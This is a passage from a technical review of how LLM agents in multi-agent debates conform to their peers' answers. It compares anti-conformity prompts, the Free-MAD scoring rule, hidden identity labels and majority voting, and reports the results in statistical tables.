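| Changed without peers | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Strict conformity | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Adopted a peer's answer only after reading reasoning | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Strict conformity probably still includes some chance changes. On GPQA, identical requests to GPT-4o produced different answers in 22.4% of pairs, so an agent that kept its answer once might have changed it on another attempt and matched a peer by accident. A second request without peers would show how many of the 960 cases this explains. The wording of the request also matters. When GPT-4o saw its previous answer, it changed that answer 16.7% of the time if told to "reconsider" and 8.8% of the time if told to "answer this question again".

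Of the 1,811 stable agents that started out wrong, 49.2% had no peer with the right answer to correct them, and only 11.3% faced a correct majority. Hao and colleagues therefore compared initially right agents with initially wrong agents that had at least one correct peer, and adjusted for how many peers shared each agent's first answer. Initially right agents adopted a wrong answer 24.4% of the time, while initially wrong agents adopted the right one 33.1% of the time. With reasoning, these rates rose to 32.1% and 40.4%.

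Reading their peers' reasoning made agents more willing to switch answers but no better at telling when they should. In signal detection terms, the threshold for switching fell from about 0.57 to 0.35, while discrimination barely changed, at 0.26 without the reasoning and 0.22 with it. Agents that had the right answer but no peer who agreed adopted a wrong answer 68.4% of the time after seeing only their peers' answers, and 95.9% of the time after reading the reasoning.

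In another experiment, a single peer presented the same wrong answer in three ways, using cases chosen because GPT-4o seemed susceptible. GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer 64.4% of the time when the peer gave only the answer, 78.2% when the peer added generic text that did not address the question, and 87.0% when the peer added a plausible but wrong argument. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash the rates were 20.0%, 11.8% and 37.2%, so only the argument made that model more likely to adopt the answer.

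The next table gives the accuracy of the group's vote on all 4,900 questions. Tokens are a measure of computing cost.

| Procedure | Accuracy | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 75.13% | 700 |
| Vote on first answers | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Vote after answering again without peers | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Vote after seeing peers' answers | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Vote after seeing answers and reasoning | 77.35% | 7,019 |

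In this group, a full debate cost 57% more than asking the agents to reconsider alone and gave the same accuracy. Each method produced the right group answer in 107 cases where the other produced a wrong one. The earlier tests of reflection by Weng and colleagues and by Qu and colleagues did not include reconsidering alone as a control.

### Instructing only the agents at risk

Some agents are much more likely to yield than others, so a developer might give an anti-conformity instruction only to the agents most likely to yield. Hao and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to identify these agents from nine measurements of the first round, including the agent's confidence, the length of its reasoning, the number of peers that share its answer and the size of the largest opposing group.

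The statistical model predicted fairly well which agents would adopt a peer's answer, ranking a randomly chosen adopter above a non-adopter 80% of the time. The figure fell to 66% for predicting which agents would abandon a right answer for a wrong one. Even among agents known to be right and stable, the useful predictor was how many peers disagreed. Four measurements that did not describe the opposition, including confidence, predicted no better than guessing.

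The agents at risk were told to "only change your answer if you can identify a concrete reason" why that answer was wrong and another was better. This instruction is nearly identical to the Anchored Reconsideration prompt that Hussain and Nielbo tested with scripted peers.

In the first test, Hao and colleagues used the answer key to select only agents whose initial answers were correct and stayed stable without peers. Among the 294 at highest risk, the instruction cut harmful revisions from 52.7% to 39.1%. In a random group of the same size, the rate fell only from 21.8% to 20.1%. Targeting worked well here, but because every agent started out right, the test couldn't show whether the instruction also stops wrong agents from correcting themselves.

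The second test used only information a developer would have. It applied the instruction to the 20% of the 5,200 agent-question pairs with the highest predicted risk of adopting a peer's answer, and separately to a random 20%. The table shows the percentage-point change within each group.

| Who received the instruction | Harmful revisions | Beneficial revisions | Wrong-to-wrong switches | Accuracy |
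|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-risk fifth | −1.44 | −2.12 | −5.48 | −0.77 |
| Random fifth | −0.67 | −1.54 | −1.44 | −1.06 |

Among the 1,040 high-risk pairs, the instruction prevented about 15 harmful revisions and 22 beneficial ones. The 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from −3.5 to +2.0 points, so the instruction may have helped slightly or done some harm. The targeting failed because it selected agents likely to switch, whether or not switching would be a mistake.

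Hao and colleagues did not give the instruction to every agent, but the random fifth is a fair sample of what would happen if they had. In that fifth, the instruction prevented more than twice as many corrections as errors, although none of those changes is distinguishable from zero. The largest effect of targeting was to prevent about 57 switches from one wrong answer to another. Such switches do not affect an agent's own accuracy, but preventing them keeps the wrong answers varied, which might help a correct minority win the vote. The results cover only individual answers, so they don't show whether this happened.

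### A warning about malicious agents

In *Free-MAD*, Cui, Fu and colleagues (2025) combined a stronger prompt with a new way of choosing the group's answer. They tell each agent that malicious agents may be spreading wrong answers. They instruct it to name the specific errors in the others' reasoning, check its own reasoning for the same errors, and keep its answer if it cannot tell whether the others are right. The prompt also includes the words "Majority opinion cannot be used as a basis for adoption".

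A scoring rule then replaces the final vote. An answer earns 20 points for each agent that starts with it. In the first round of debate, it gains 10 points for each agent that keeps it and 15 for each that switches to it, and loses 12.5 for each that abandons it. Later rounds count for less. If three of four agents start with B and one with D, and one B agent switches to D in the first round, a final vote would be tied, but B wins 67.5 to 45.

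Cui and colleagues tested the prompt and the scoring rule separately, mostly in groups that mixed a small Qwen model with a large one.

| Debate prompt | Group's answer chosen by | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Vote | 54.06% | 62.71% |
| Anti-conformity | Vote | 55.73% | 62.50% |
| Ordinary | Scoring rule | 61.41% | 69.17% |
| Anti-conformity | Scoring rule | 64.43% | 70.42% |

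With a vote, the anti-conformity prompt raised accuracy by 1.7 points after one round and lowered it by 0.2 after two, a loss of one question out of 480. With the scoring rule, the prompt raised accuracy by 3.0 points after one round and 1.3 after two. The scoring rule itself added 6 to 9 points, so it accounts for most of the method's gain.

The prompt's effect also varied by subject. After two rounds with a vote, it raised accuracy on one set of word problems from 62.5% to 70.0% but lowered it by five percentage points on both competition mathematics and cryptography. Each set had 80 questions, so these changes amount to only four to six questions. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt can make weaker models rigid, so that they fail to switch to correct reasoning.

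The scoring rule assumes that an agent told to resist its peers will switch only when it has found a better answer. *Group Perspective Matters* objects that nobody can judge an individual agent's reasoning during a debate without the answer key. Hao and colleagues' counts support this objection for ordinary debates, where only 349 of the 960 strict-conformity switches led to the right answer.

The rule may instead work because it gives so much weight to the first answers, which the agents produced independently. Cui and colleagues observe that a vote on those answers can beat the result of a debate, but they do not report the vote's average accuracy, so their results do not show whether Free-MAD improves on it. They do report that one round of Free-MAD matched or beat two rounds of ordinary debate, though a vote on the first answers would need no debate rounds.

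Making agents oppose one another outright can hurt performance more. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found that collaborative debates consistently outperformed adversarial ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, the adversarial method Div-MAD averaged 38.2%, compared with 51.0% for one agent answering directly.

### Hiding which answer is the agent's own

An ordinary debate prompt labels one answer as the agent's "most recent opinion" and the rest as other agents' opinions. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, removed these labels and listed the answers in random order, so the prompt no longer showed which answer was the agent's own. This change requires no training and no extra model calls.

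In the main test, each agent saw one peer, a copy of the same model. The table shows what agents did when the two disagreed on medical questions from MMLU. In the disagreements the table leaves out, they gave a third answer.

| Model | Adopted peer's answer, labels shown | Kept own, labels shown | Adopted peer's answer, labels hidden | Kept own, labels hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 80.0% | 19.2% | 51.2% | 48.8% |
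| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.9% | 27.4% | 49.8% | 47.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.3% | 39.2% | 39.2% | 54.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 40.4% | 48.6% | 40.8% | 47.5% |

The labels shifted agents toward the peer's answer in 18 of the 20 combinations of five models and four question sets. Part of this effect may come from the prompt's wording, which requests an "updated response" right after presenting the agent's own opinion. An agent might take that as a hint to change its answer, much as GPT-4o changed its answer more often when told to reconsider.

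The even split with hidden labels does not show that agents judged the arguments on their merits. Both answers come from the same model, and an agent choosing between them at random would also adopt its peer's answer half the time. The rates of harmful and beneficial revisions are more informative. For Qwen2.5 32B on the medical questions, hiding the labels cut the harmful rate by 64.3% and the beneficial rate by only 14.9%, a far better ratio than with most anti-conformity instructions.

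The group's accuracy nevertheless stayed about the same in the three models for which Choi and colleagues report it. They argue that hiding labels adds no new evidence, so the urn model predicts no gain. But the urn model also implies that agents cannot favor right answers over wrong ones, and Qwen2.5 32B evidently did. A simpler explanation is that the agents seldom disagreed. The published rates for Qwen2.5 32B suggest as few as 125 disagreements among 1,360 answers, which would limit how much the group's accuracy could change.

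An agent can also still see the majority when labels are hidden. If its four peers all chose D, it would see four Ds and one B. On every benchmark, the labels influenced Qwen2.5 7B less when it faced four disagreeing peers than when it faced one, so hiding them probably protects less against a false majority than against a single peer.

Hiding identities could also make agents miss real expertise. Agents followed a peer described as a doctor a third less often when that label was hidden, and the same was true of a peer described as a general assistant. The two peers were about equally accurate, however, so the test could not show the harm of ignoring a true expert.

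### Whether less yielding improves the group

If five agents are each right 60% of the time on two-option questions and err independently, a majority vote is right 68% of the time. If all five then copy the same randomly chosen member, the group's accuracy falls to 60%, the same as a single agent's. But if they all copy the initial majority, the group's answer doesn't change and accuracy stays at 68%. The effect of yielding on the vote therefore depends on which answer the agents converge on, as well as how readily they yield.

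In their voting study, Choi and colleagues tested two rules that made Qwen2.5 7B agents follow the majority more closely. One had agents keep any answer that matched the majority, and the other gave each agent a 30% chance of adopting the majority's answer. After five rounds, both rules had improved on ordinary debate, with scores of 75.2% and 75.8% against 70.8% in the same comparison. Nearly all the improvement came from the two mathematics sets, and neither rule beat the 76.9% from voting on the agents' first answers.

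An idealized rule that locked in any right answer as soon as an agent gave it reached 82.9%. This result shows how much a group could gain from agents that resist only when they are right, but applying the rule requires knowing the right answers.

Discussion can also correct mistakes that a vote would leave in place, though GPT-4o did this mainly when the right answer already had support. Hao and colleagues varied how many of an agent's four peers were right when the agent itself had started out wrong. Such agents reached the right answer 5.6% of the time with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. With three correct peers, a vote would have been right anyway, which helps explain why reading the peers' reasoning raised individual accuracy on disputed questions from 42.2% to 45.9% without improving the group's vote.

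No result here shows that an anti-conformity instruction makes a group more accurate than a vote on its first answers. Such an instruction mainly reduces how much the agents influence one another, and a vote taken before they talk removes that influence completely with less computation. The results for CPP suggest that groups of different models may gain more from talking, and live debates between two agents improved when one of them had received Persuasion-Balanced Training. CPP and Persuasion-Balanced Training both try to make the exchange more selective.

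The main finding from scripted peers also held in the live group. Anchored Reconsideration reduced receptivity more than it increased resistance with scripted peers, and a nearly identical instruction prevented more corrections than errors in the live group. The rates of yielding differed, however. Hao and colleagues showed GPT-4o three scripted peers with the same wrong answer and one with the right answer, on questions it had answered correctly, and it adopted the wrong answer in 4.1% of cases. In the live group, stable agents with a right answer and only one peer who agreed with them adopted a wrong answer 41.6% of the time.

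This is probably because real peers mostly disagree about hard questions. A test that scripts a false majority for every question can therefore greatly understate how often a model yields in a real dispute, though it may overstate how often disputes occur. Disputes can be very rare among copies of one model, because the copies often make the same errors. Five copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash disagreed on only 141 of the 4,900 questions, so an instruction about handling disagreement could matter for at most 3% of them.
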